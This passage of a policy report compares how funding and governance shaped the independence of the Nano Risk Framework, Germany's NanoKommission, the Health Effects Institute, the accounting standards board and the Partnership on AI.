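The two bodies also differed in how much control they gave Environmental Defense. On the Council, it would have been one participant among many, under voting rules that outsiders could not easily find. With DuPont, it wrote half the document and could presumably have withheld its name from a text it disliked. Scott Walsh, who had attended the Council's first meeting without joining, helped to lead the drafting. The group's change of mind could therefore reflect a wish for real influence as easily as a dislike of industry funding.

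### The Nano Risk Framework on one material

The partners published a draft of their Nano Risk Framework for comment in February 2007 and added about 15 pages in response. The final version, published on 21 June 2007, is about 100 pages long. It sets out six steps for a company to follow and ends with a 14-page worksheet.

DuPont tried it on materials including zero-valent iron, which is ordinary metallic iron in very small particles. Engineers can inject the particles into polluted groundwater, where they react with certain industrial solvents and break them down. The iron is a demanding test case because using it means releasing it into the environment. The details below about wells and equipment are illustrations of what each step would require.

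1. Describe the material and its use. The company records what the particles consist of, including any coating, and that it intends to pump them underground.
2. Profile the life cycle. The company compiles the material's properties, its hazards, and the exposures it could cause from manufacture to disposal. For iron, the people exposed would include workers who mix the powder and anyone who drinks from a nearby well.
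3. Evaluate the risks. Risk depends on both hazard and exposure, so a toxic particle that never reaches anyone poses little risk. Where data are missing, the company makes a "reasonable worst-case" assumption. If nobody knows how far the particles travel, it might assume that they reach the well.
4. Assess ways to manage the risks, such as closed mixing equipment or monitoring wells around the site.
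5. Decide whether to continue, document the reasons, and share "appropriate" information with people inside and outside the company.
6. Review the decision on a schedule, and again whenever important new data arrive.

Instrument Business Outlook's *Nanotechnology* reports that DuPont put off testing the iron until it had more information about some of the risks. The procedure can therefore delay a project, at least in a company willing to accept the delay.

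The fifth step is the weak point because the company both makes the decision and judges which information is appropriate to share. Chen (2007) points out in *Nanotech Critics Warn Against Industry Self-Regulation* that the guidelines allow producers to go ahead when information is incomplete. Another company with the same gaps in its data could have chosen a milder worst case and started pumping while still following the Framework, and the public would probably never have heard about it.

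### Many downloads, little evidence of use

The group, by then renamed Environmental Defense Fund, announced with DuPont that people in nearly 100 countries had downloaded the Framework more than 3,000 times in its first year (Environmental Defense Fund, 2008). DuPont had required it for all its own nanotechnology work and published three case studies. General Electric recommended it, and Nanostellar, a small company, said it was using it on its catalysts. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, encouraged insurers to look for evidence that the projects they covered had followed the Framework.

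By March 2011 the website had received about 21,000 visitors and the Framework had been downloaded about 10,000 times. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) takes these figures from a talk by a DuPont official. Downloads averaged a little over 200 a month, almost the same rate as in the first year, so interest had lasted. In 2011, four years after the Framework came out, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards for industry, based its own standard for evaluating nanomaterial risks on it.

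None of this shows that companies handled materials more safely. Abbott and colleagues found little public information about whether firms applied the Framework or what happened when they did. They found the same for most of the eleven voluntary schemes they reviewed, none of which did significant monitoring or gave firms a strong incentive to comply. Insurers could have provided that incentive by charging more to firms that had not done the assessment, but Lloyd's only encouraged insurers to ask firms whether they had done it.

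Critics told Goode's magazine that the Framework favoured large firms, which have toxicologists on staff, over small developers. The British safety site safenano.org welcomed the document but criticised it for relying too much on animal tests and too little on tests in cell cultures. A second edition could have dealt with these technical disagreements, but the most serious opposition was to having such a document at all.

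### The open letter of April 2007

Twenty organisations rejected the draft in the Civil Society-Labor Coalition's *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007). They included the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the United Steelworkers, Greenpeace and three branches of Friends of the Earth. ETC Group and the Natural Resources Defense Council, the other two groups that had turned down the Council in 2004, also signed.

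The signatories argued that companies and officials had often used voluntary rules to delay or weaken binding ones. They had also decided not to comment on the draft, because even their "skeptical participation" might help legitimise it as a basis for policy. This is an unusually strict form of the fear of co-optation, since it treats criticism as a kind of endorsement. George Kimbrell of the International Center for Technology Assessment, a signatory, told Gale in *Labor/environmental coalition rejects nanotechnology treatise* that Environmental Defense and DuPont "do not represent us" and that the work belonged in a public process run by federal agencies.

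The signatories objected to a company and one chosen ally taking over a job they thought belonged to government. They did not complain in the letter about who paid, and they would presumably have objected just as much if a foundation had covered every cost.

Industry lawyers were unimpressed. Mark Mansour, a Washington lawyer, told Gale that companies knew the most about nanotechnology and that the agencies lacked the money to do what the coalition wanted. Technology Law Source's *Environmental Defense not green enough according to new coalition* (2007) objected that the letter made no substantive criticism, and that the unions in particular had missed a chance to say which hazards worried their members. The complaint about the unions has some merit, since comments did change the draft and the unions knew things about factory floors that neither partner was likely to know. But detailed comments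 would have undercut the coalition's main argument, that this was the wrong place to have the discussion.

A study of 177 people in focus groups in three American cities gives some evidence of public opinion. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies commissioned it in 2005, and SourceWatch's *Nanotechnology PR* summarises it. Only 11% of participants thought voluntary standards would be adequate, while 55% wanted government control beyond them and the rest were mostly unsure. But 76% considered a ban until further study an overreaction, whereas many of the coalition's members wanted a complete moratorium. The participants' views were closer to Environmental Defense's stated position than to those of DuPont's critics or the advocates of self-regulation.

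Environmental Defense does not seem to have answered the letter point by point. Its general position was that partnerships complement regulation, and the Framework states that it is no substitute for regulation or public discussion. The group's actions were consistent with that position. Environmental Defense Fund's *Envestors Update* (2005) lists its recommendations to the US National Academy of Sciences' journal, including $100 million a year of federal money for risk research and updated regulation alongside corporate standards. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to give up its one reliable means of reviewing certain nanomaterials before manufacture, the group's scientist Richard Denison criticized the decision as bad policy in Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Actions on Health Risks of Nanomaterials Called "Too Little, Too Late"*.

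This answers the suspicion that working with DuPont had made the group compliant, but it only partly answers the fear of delay. A regulator looking for a reason to wait can cite a voluntary framework whatever its writers intended. Five years after the letter, Abbott and colleagues described most official measures as preliminary or incremental, but they attributed this caution mainly to the variety of the materials, the speed of change, gaps in the data and the hope of large benefits. The American measures included a rule requiring makers of carbon nanotubes to report new products and uses before marketing them. During the same years, the European Union adopted labelling and safety requirements for nanomaterials in cosmetics, even though it also had many voluntary codes. The coalition's prediction of delay may have come true in the United States, but the Framework was probably a minor cause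 at most.

The coalition had also warned that the Framework would become a starting point for policy. That prediction was more accurate, because ISO's standard made the Framework one.

### The German NanoKommission

Germany's federal government set up the NanoKommission in 2006 to advise it on the benefits and risks of nanotechnology. Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, a retired state secretary, chaired it. Public money paid for its final report, *Responsible Use of Nanotechnologies* (Grobe, 2010). The report gives eighteen members for the second phase, but the list of participants accounts for sixteen seats.

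| Sector | Seats listed |
|---|---|
| Companies and a trade association | BASF, Evonik Degussa, Henkel, Nanogate, German Chemical Industry Association |
| Government | Ministries for research, environment and consumer protection; one state ministry |
| Civil society | Friends of the Earth Germany, the consumer federation, the trade union confederation, a Protestant academy |
| Universities | Free University of Berlin, Bremen |
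| Chair | Catenhusen |

Industry was well short of a majority, but only one of the listed seats belonged to an environmental group. Much of the work took place in groups of 20 to 25 people. *The NanoDialogue*, from the German Environment Ministry, records that more than 300 experts took part in these groups voluntarily over the commission's two phases. The state could therefore pay for the meetings, but each organisation still had to find the staff time.

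In 2008 the commission agreed on five principles for companies: define who is responsible for nanomaterials, be open about data and processes, talk to outside groups, set up risk management, and take responsibility along the supply chain. In the second phase its working groups wrote checklists for judging a material before full data existed. One includes questions such as whether annual production exceeds 100 kilograms and whether the particles are fibre-shaped, and users can answer "data gap". Environmental groups proposed a set of design principles called "Green Nano", and the commission recommended developing it further. The commission also called for more research on risks and for specific data requirements in the European Union's main chemicals law.

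Hardly any companies took up the five principles. In the winter of 2009–10 the chemical industry association surveyed 40 of its member companies. Seventeen answered the questions about the principles, and none referred to them explicitly. Eighteen months after the commission approved the principles, its working group found no company or trade association that mentioned them in its literature, although some had helped to write them. Few of the smaller firms interviewed by telephone had heard of the commission, and none knew the principles.

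Companies replied that they already followed similar codes of their own. Everyone in the working group accepted that these could protect people equally well, but outsiders had no way to check. The members also disagreed about what the principles committed them to. According to a NanoKommission working-group report, industry saw the principles as a sensible framework and did not consider them a voluntary commitment. By the end of 2010, four organisations had endorsed them by name. BASF was the only company, and the others were a trade association, the statutory accident insurers and a federal institute.

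Some members proposed making public grants conditional on a binding commitment to the principles. The federal institute for occupational safety adopted this policy, but industry members and representatives of some ministries opposed it. The condition could have been powerful because the federal government was spending about €400 million a year on nanotechnology research. But about 950 German companies were developing or selling nanotechnology, and the government, like the American one, wanted them to succeed.

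Independent monitoring faced the same difficulty. Members said that credible checks would need transparent methods, outside verification and money from external donors. The chemical industry association offered to add questions to its regular survey of its own members and let auditors check the answers. Under that plan, industry would have run the check on principles that a publicly funded body had written.

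### Trust, and what members could say

In *Trust as Glue in Nanotechnology Governance Networks* (2011), the political scientist Heidrun Åm examines three episodes in the commission's work and concludes that participants developed trust, recognition and a sense of responsibility for one another. That probably helped them agree on principles and checklists that none of them could have imposed on the rest.

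But Åm also finds that such meetings can limit what participants think can be said, or even thought. Members who value their relations with one another may stop raising demands that would strain those relations, and may start to control which information reaches a wider audience. The forum can then shut out people outside the group, whom it was meant to include. Public funding does not prevent this, because it can happen without a sponsor.

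One episode in the commission's final report is at least consistent with this. In 2009 the Federal Environment Agency advised people to minimise or avoid products that could release nanomaterials until a full risk assessment had ruled out grounds for concern. The commission debated the advice heatedly in January 2010, and critics objected particularly to the public relations work that accompanied it. Grobe does not identify the critics, and they may have had a fair complaint about exaggeration. Still, members of a body committed to openness objected most to how a public agency had publicised a warning.

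*Regulating the unknown*, Åm's dissertation on Germany and Britain, places the commission in a wider pattern in which governments and industry, after the bitter dispute over genetically modified crops, used codes and stakeholder forums to prevent conflict over nanotechnology. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a close reading of policy language and a few cases, so it cannot establish how often a particular member kept quiet or what that member would have said.

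Environmental and consumer groups thought the commission's working definition of a nanomaterial, typically anything smaller than 100 nanometres, was too narrow. The commission made no joint recommendation on labelling, a public register of products, or requiring nano-specific tests before a substance could be registered, because its members could not agree. These were among the measures that would have restricted companies most. The commission seems to have needed consensus to recommend anything. If so, industry could block these measures with only a minority of seats. Unions, environmental groups and consumer groups also said companies' use of the principles had fallen short of their expectations.

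The European Union meanwhile adopted part of what the commission could not agree on. In April 2009 the European Parliament backed labels and a register, and that November the Union adopted the cosmetics law, which required manufacturers to print "(nano)" beside the relevant ingredients from 2013. The German groups could pursue labelling at EU level while still talking to industry at home.

The commission also published its members' disagreements, with tables comparing their positions on regulation, so a group could take part without appearing to endorse the outcome. The Framework offered outsiders nothing comparable. The groups' dissatisfaction did not end the German dialogue. The commission recommended continuing it with the same participants, and it lasted in various forms until 2023, according to the German Environment Ministry's *NanoDialogue of the German Government*.

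### Objections that a different funder does not remove

The Natural Resources Defense Council's responses to the two bodies give the clearest comparison. In 2004 its representative's stated worry about the nanotechnology Council was industry's money. In 2007 the group condemned a project in which the environmental partner had foundation-backed support and no known payment from DuPont. Environmental Defense Fund's *National Research Council*, a joint statement, records that the group was lobbying alongside DuPont in the same period for more federal attention to nanotechnology's risks, so DuPont's presence was not the obstacle. As with the Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary scheme two years earlier, removing the industry money was not enough to win the group's support.

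Environmental Defense may have needed different funding, but it gained equal authorship at the same time, so the case can't separate the effects of the two. Some German groups were less particular about a company's role. BASF Dialogueforum Nano's *Information and Transparency Along the Product Life Cycle of Nanomaterials* (2010) lists two consumer organisations, an environmental research institute and a representative of the Catholic Church as members of BASF's own forum, alongside at least nine BASF employees. BASF presumably paid for the forum. The national consumer federation sat on both this forum and the NanoKommission, which already gave it a publicly funded route to BASF.

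Public funding also did not give the commission control over companies' information. One working group tried its checklist for comparing benefits and risks on five products, including a glass cleaner, plastic bottles and awning fabric. Only the results for the bottles and the awning fabric appeared in full. Companies withheld results where they already had a scientific risk evaluation, saying readers might misinterpret the results. The environmental and consumer groups were disappointed, but the commission had no power to make the companies publish.

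## Two older bodies that limited their funders' control: air-pollution research and accounting standards

The Health Effects Institute, an American non-profit that studies air pollution, publishes all the results of the research it funds, including those its sponsors dislike. The NanoKommission could not do this because companies owned the information it wanted. The institute commissions its own studies and has access to all the data behind them, although vehicle makers have paid roughly half the cost of its main work for most of its history. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for American companies, gets most of its money from the companies that must follow those rules. These companies have been required to pay since 2002.

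### Matched funding at the Health Effects Institute

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms, and each side produced "dueling, defensive science" that did little to advance understanding, as the institute's then president Greenbaum (2022) recalls in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. The head of the agency and the companies' chief executives decided to produce the science jointly and launched the institute in 1980, with Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, as its chair.

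EPA and the industry each pay about half of the Health Effects Institute's core budget. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 24 manufacturers among the funders, and by 2000 there were 28. EPA granted the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

Matched funding helps because the two funders usually want different things. The agency has to defend its pollution limits in court, and the companies have to spend money to meet them. If the institute favoured either side without good evidence, the other could stop paying. A forum becomes timid when only industry can threaten to withdraw, but here the threat discourages bias toward either side. Matching gives much less protection on a subject that both funders would prefer to avoid.

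The agency's head and the main industry sponsors must both approve the institute's directors, so each side can presumably block a candidate who seems allied with the other. Most of the eleven board members in 2025 were professors or former heads of scientific institutions, and none listed a carmaker or the EPA as an employer.

The board appoints two scientific committees without needing the sponsors' approval. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition. The Review Committee, which has different members, examines the results and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with them. Because the Review Committee did not choose the studies, it can criticise a weak design more freely than the Research Committee could. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give the institute a full report of every analysis they performed, which makes it hard to leave out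 those that found nothing.

Sponsors keep some influence over what the institute studies. It writes a research plan every five years, partly in response to what its government and industry sponsors say they need, and renews its funding on the same cycle. Companies could therefore press for research that is accurate but harmless to them, a tactic that Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction. To do so, the companies would have to persuade the agency as well as the institute.

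The institute takes no position on policy. According to Greenbaum, its board worried that if it did, people would read later results as support for that position. This rule probably makes the institute more acceptable to both sides that fund it, but it also limits how far other forums can copy its model. A body that writes guidance has to recommend something, and at least one of its funders may dislike the recommendation.

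Civil-society groups mostly advise the institute. None of the 2025 directors listed a campaign group as an employer, but the advisory council for the institute's community research included organisers from local groups and a scientist from the Environmental Defense Fund. The Fund, under its earlier name, had declined to join the nanotechnology Council in 2004. Its scientist's presence suggests that the Fund can tolerate industry money when a public agency also pays, though the decisions are two decades apart and advising is a smaller commitment than membership.

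### The reanalysis of two studies of soot

In 1997 the EPA set new limits on fine particles, those smaller than 2.5 micrometres across, which come largely from burning fuel. It relied partly on two studies that had followed adults for years, the Harvard Six Cities Study and a larger study using American Cancer Society data. In both, people in more polluted cities died at higher rates, even after the researchers allowed for smoking and other differences.

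Industry and members of Congress wanted the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and refused to give health records to industry lawyers, according to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*. The EPA negotiated a compromise. Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to the team it chose.

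The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the precautions. A panel of nine experts supervised the work. The institute excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies but included critics. Panel member Suresh Moolgavkar had questioned whether such studies properly accounted for smoking, and another member, Sverre Vedal, had questioned whether a few years of pollution readings could support conclusions about long-term effects. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The panel checked whether the leading candidates had links to the original researchers or had done research meant to advance a position on the new limits, then recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

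An advisory board with members from industry, government, universities and non-governmental organisations commented on the plan, and the institute presented it for public comment in April 1998. The team worked on the health records in a secure computing facility and had to return or dispose of its copies when it finished.

The team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the original calculations. The table compares the results as relative risks, meaning the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted, after adjustment for other differences.

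| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
| Gap in fine particles between most and least polluted city (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Original relative risk | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk in the reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |

The original researchers had made a few errors in coding and in choosing participants, but correcting the errors barely changed the results. The audit could not cover the Cancer Society study's air-quality data, so the team built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same results.

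The two studies' estimates of the effect still differed. If each additional microgram multiplies the death rate by the same factor, as the standard model assumes, the reanalysed figures can be put on a common scale. An increase of 10 micrograms raises the death rate by 1.28^(10/18.6) − 1, or about 14%, in the Six Cities data and by 1.18^(10/24.5) − 1, or about 7%, in the Cancer Society data. Krewski's team had confirmed that both groups' calculations were correct, but had not settled how many people soot kills.

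The team then tested whether the association held when it changed the analysis. It added personal characteristics that the original analyses had left out, such as exercise and marital status, and features of whole cities, such as income, temperature and the number of hospital beds. Most of these made little difference. In the Six Cities data, the association weakened substantially when the team accounted for the overall fall in particle levels over time, but it remained statistically significant. The association seemed stronger among people who had not finished high school.

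Sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning fuels that contain sulfur, posed more of a problem. Neighboring cities tend to have similar air and death rates, so they are not fully independent evidence. When Krewski's team allowed for this, the association between particles and deaths weakened. It weakened further when they added sulfur dioxide, whose own association with deaths persisted. If the gas, or something that accompanies it, causes part of the harm, cutting particles alone would save fewer lives than the original figures implied. The institute's reviewers warned that the geographical correction might be too strong for pollutants that spread across whole regions, as fine particles do. They agreed with Krewski's team that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

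Supporters of the limits welcomed the result. The president of the American Lung Association said that it "vindicates EPA" and should silence talk of "junk science" (San Diego Earth Times, *New health research 'vindicates' EPA; soot particles are deadly, Lung Association notes*). Lester Grant, who ran the agency's centre for environmental assessment, said that newer studies "very substantially confirm the original findings" (quoted in California Healthline, *EPA Study Review Links Soot to Early Deaths*). Both had wanted this answer, so their approval is weak evidence that the process had won trust.

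The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, acknowledged the extensive reanalysis in *The Ongoing Clean Air Debate* but maintained in *The Debate over Clean Air* (2001) that the evidence had yet to implicate fine particles as a serious threat to public health. The Health Effects Institute's own reviewers had written that no single study of this kind can establish a cause. The reanalysis mainly removed the suspicion that the original researchers were hiding something in their data, so people who opposed the rule for other reasons could continue to oppose it.

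The vehicle makers had helped pay for work that strengthened the case for a costly regulation, which is good evidence that they did not control the institute. The work is weaker evidence of independence from the EPA, the other main funder, because the result suited the agency. The sulfur dioxide finding is better evidence of that independence, since it complicated the agency's argument and the institute put it in the opening summary.

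### Uneven matching in 2025

The two halves of the Health Effects Institute's funding are no longer equal. The accounts in its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) give the following income for years ending in June.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air-pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
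| Other income | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

In one year, the EPA's air-pollution grants fell from 45% to 30% of the combined total of those grants and industry contributions. This measure is rough because the industry supporters include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of the industry money may have gone to energy work. With its energy contracts included, the EPA supplied 56% of all income, slightly more than the year before, but more of its money was tied to research on oil and gas production.

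The institute's published accounts stop in June 2025, and the EPA's later budgets are only indirect evidence of the institute's finances since then. Congress kept the agency's funding largely intact for fiscal year 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*. For fiscal year 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a cut of $1.8 billion, or 20%. The agency has also broken up its Office of Research and Development, as E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports, and that office had been the institute's partner.

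There is no known rule for what happens if one payer withdraws. Industry's contribution stayed almost the same when the agency's main grant halved, so a cut by one side does not seem to trigger a cut by the other. At the end of June 2025 the institute held only about $2.1 million free of donors' restrictions, enough for roughly seven weeks of spending.

Losing a single company would hardly matter. The 2025 report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors, and if they paid all the industry money in equal shares, each would provide about 2% of total income. The EPA's departure would be far more serious, because the air-pollution programme would become an industry-funded forum. Its unusually good procedures, including the committees and the publication rule, could survive, but no funder with opposing interests would be left to object if they weakened. If all the companies left instead,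 they could again dismiss the research as the regulator's own.

Matching could also fail even if both payers kept contributing. It relies on the agency wanting evidence that might justify strict limits. An administration that wanted to loosen the limits would share the companies' interest, and neither payer would have much reason to restrain the other.

### The compulsory levy for accounting standards

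Accounting rules affect how much profit a company can report, so companies and their auditors care a great deal about them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body under the Financial Accounting Foundation, writes the rules for American companies. Before 2002, the FASB relied partly on voluntary contributions, including from the accounting firms that had to apply its rules. A donor that disliked a proposed rule could give less the next year.

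Congress changed the arrangement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 109 of the Act makes the Board's whole budget payable from an annual fee, as the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) explains. The SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission) regulates American financial markets and recognises the Board's standards for the purposes of securities law. Companies with publicly traded shares pay the fee in proportion to their market value. If the fee totalled $50 million, a company with 1% of the combined market value would owe $500,000, even if it objected to the Board's latest rule.

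This compulsory levy removed the most direct form of financial pressure, because companies can't punish the Board by withholding money. It also stopped companies from benefiting from the standards while others paid for them. When the SEC approved the first fee in 2003, the Foundation told it that neither the Foundation nor the Board would accept contributions from the accounting profession. The Board may still earn money in other ways, such as selling publications, if this does not endanger its "actual or perceived independence".

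The levy is also less vulnerable to budget politics than the Health Effects Institute's grant. Under the U.S. Code, the fees are not public money of the United States, so the Board does not need Congress to appropriate its funds each year.

But the SEC reviews the fee every year, which gives it power over the Board. In 2007 the SEC reportedly delayed the budget for more than four months, until the Board's parent organization gave the SEC more say over Board appointments. A similar fee supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors. The SEC cut that body's fee by 18.4% for 2026, and some observers told CFO Dive that they expected the smaller budget to limit enforcement. Sarbanes-Oxley took away the companies' power to withhold money and gave some of that power to their regulator. This is an improvement if the regulator acts in the public interest, but voters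 and investors now have to watch the regulator instead.

The levy did not protect the Board from companies' other means of influence. Companies can lobby Congress, and they employ many of the people who understand the rules well enough to comment on a draft. In March 2009, six years after the levy began, members of Congress pressed the Board's chairman to relax the rules on valuing assets at market prices, which were forcing banks to report large losses during the financial crisis. The Board eased its guidance within weeks.

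A levy also does not give a vote to the people affected by the decisions. It would have addressed Jennifer Sass's worry about the nanotechnology Council's funding, but not Pat Mooney's complaint about the countries the Council left out.

### A model that nanotechnology did not adopt

In July 2006 Andrew Maynard, the chief science adviser of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, suggested the Health Effects Institute as a possible model for research funded jointly by government and industry. His *Nanotechnology: A Research Strategy for Addressing Risk* (2006) put federal spending on highly relevant risk research at about $11 million in 2005, or 1% of the nanotechnology budget. He wanted at least $100 million of federal money over two years, plus contributions from industry.

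At a hearing in November 2005, the House Committee on Science had already asked witnesses, including DuPont and Environmental Defense, who should fund the research (*Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology*, 2006). Environmental Defense wanted only public money, and Denison (2005) had made the case for this in April in *A proposal to increase federal funding of nanotechnology risk research*. Two years later, the Environmental Defense Fund (2007) proposed that a federal entity with its own budget and management direct the research, because the existing initiative was both promoting nanotechnology and overseeing its risks. Maynard shared that concern but also wanted companies to pay part of the cost.

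Nobody built a nanotechnology version of the institute, and there is no known public explanation. Cost is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. Even for a body as large as the institute is today, each side would have had to pay only about $5 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the government was spending on nanotechnology.

A more likely obstacle was that nobody in government could commit the public half. The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinated the federal programme but did not control its budget, which congressional committees divided among separate agencies. The initiative could only advise them. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, had begun with one agency that needed the research for its own regulations and whose head could make a deal with the companies. Federal spending on risk research also stayed low. Maynard (2008) put spending on highly relevant research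 at $13 million for 2006, barely more than the year before.

Companies also had less reason to pay their half. Vehicle makers were already legally required to test their emissions when they agreed to fund the institute, and a joint body gave them a more credible way to do it. Makers of nanomaterials had no comparable duty. When planners proposed a public-private partnership called NanoHealth, prospective members wanted to know what they would get for their investment. The *NanoHealth Enterprise Coordination Meeting Summary* listed benefits including shared expertise, common methods and more predictable regulation. A company could expect to get much of this without contributing, as long as others did.

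Many companies preferred the government to pay for risk research. Denison (2007) told Congress that the companies and non-governmental organisations lobbying together for more of this research considered federal research essential. Their request was reasonable, since basic measuring methods benefit everyone, but it did not include an offer to match the federal money.

A compulsory levy would have required even more of the government. The SEC knows which companies have publicly traded shares and can calculate what each is worth. Nobody had a similar list of nanomaterial makers, and regulators were still unsure which nanomaterials counted as new substances. Congress would have had to define the material, make its producers register and then charge them, all while it was subsidising the industry.

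## The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is an American non-profit in which companies, universities and civil-society groups write guidance on artificial intelligence. Technology companies fund it voluntarily. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016. Apple joined in January 2017, when Tom Gruber, a co-founder of Siri, and six other people took seats on the first board, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017).

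Multi-year grants from these companies supported the Partnership at first, but the founders gave outsiders a clearer share of control than the nanotechnology Council did. They recruited six directors from civil-society groups, universities and philanthropy to serve with six from companies, and the Partnership publishes its rule for dividing the seats.

### An equal board

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require as many directors from non-profit organisations as from for-profit companies, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind, which belong to the same corporate group, share one seat on the board. Companies hold every seat at the Frontier Model Forum, a later AI body.

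Directors oversee the finances, approve the overall research plan and strategy, and decide which organisations may join. They do not decide what individual projects conclude, so a company director is not supposed to rewrite a recommendation that would hurt the company's profits, and a director from a civil-society group is not supposed to insist on a stronger one.

Partners have fewer rights than directors. They can attend meetings, sit on working groups and help with drafting, but the published rules mention no vote for them on strategy or on who becomes a director. Companies make an annual donation, while non-profits pay nothing.

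The board is balanced only if OpenAI counts as a non-profit. Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) names 14 directors. Seven worked for companies such as Apple, Meta and Microsoft, six came from universities, think tanks, philanthropy and the BBC, and one came from OpenAI. The report lists OpenAI among the Partnership's civil-society partners. OpenAI had a non-profit parent, but it also sold one of the world's best-known AI products.

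Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, lists 18 outside directors. According to the affiliations in the annual reports, nine worked for non-profits or public bodies, eight for companies, and one for OpenAI, so this time the sides are equal only if OpenAI counts as a company. The count is rough because a tax return can include directors who served for only part of the year.

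A bigger limitation is that "non-profit" covers much more than civil-society groups. Of the nine directors from outside business in 2024, only Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) worked for a campaign group. In August 2025, the Partnership on AI announced that Christina Colclough, who works on workers' rights and founded The Why Not Lab, had joined the board. Advocates for people whom AI might harm therefore hold far fewer than half the seats.

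Employees of founding or early funders also chaired the board for most of its history, first Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and then, from 2023, Jerremy Holland of Apple. In early 2026 the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora of the BBC to succeed Holland.

### From company grants towards foundation money

ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects figures from the Partnership's tax returns. The table gives them in millions of dollars.

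| Year | Total income | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The early donors gave far more than the Partnership could spend at once. It then ran deficits for five years in a row, totaling $7.3 million, and covered them from its savings. Savings help a forum keep operating if a displeased donor stops giving. At the end of 2018, the Partnership's net assets could have covered almost two years of spending at the 2019 rate, but by the end of 2023 they would have lasted about ten months.

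The published returns do not list how much each donor gave, but the 2024 return includes a calculation that shows how concentrated the giving was. To remain a public charity, an American non-profit has to show that its support is reasonably broad. It adds up each donor's gifts over five years and sets aside any amount above 2% of its total support. The Partnership's total support for 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the threshold was about $0.7 million per donor. The amounts above that threshold totalled $15.0 million.

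Six companies made the founding grants. If the same number of donors accounted for all of that excess, together they would have given 15.0 + (6 × 0.7) = $19.2 million, or 58% of all donations in those years. If they gave equal amounts, each provided about 10%, so losing one would have hurt the Partnership but not closed it. There may have been more large donors, and some of them may be foundations.

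The earliest known split of income by type of donor is for 2024. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 80% from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources. For 2025, Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 53% from companies and 47% from philanthropy. Excluding other sources, the companies' share fell from 85% in 2024 to 53% in 2025.

The 2025 report gives no total in dollars, so it is unclear whether foundations gave more or companies gave less. If companies had again given about $7.2 million, the amount implied by the 2024 percentages, foundations would have given $6.4 million, roughly five times as much as the year before, and total income would have been $13.6 million, the highest ever. If total income had instead stayed at $9.0 million, companies would have cut their giving by a third, to $4.8 million.

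Accounting may also exaggerate the change. American charities generally record a multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it unconditionally. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a $750,000 grant from 2025 that covers just over three years, so the 2025 figures may include money for 2026 to 2028. But foundation support continued in May 2026, when the Partnership received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund, according to Partnership on AI (2026).

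The Partnership treats its main company donations as general support that donors can't earmark for particular projects. This stops a company such as Amazon from paying for a study of a subject it would like the Partnership to cover, but the company can still leave if it dislikes the results. The rule applies only to "primary" company funding. In December 2024 the Partnership and Microsoft announced a fund for a new group of AI experts, which looks like company support for a named activity.

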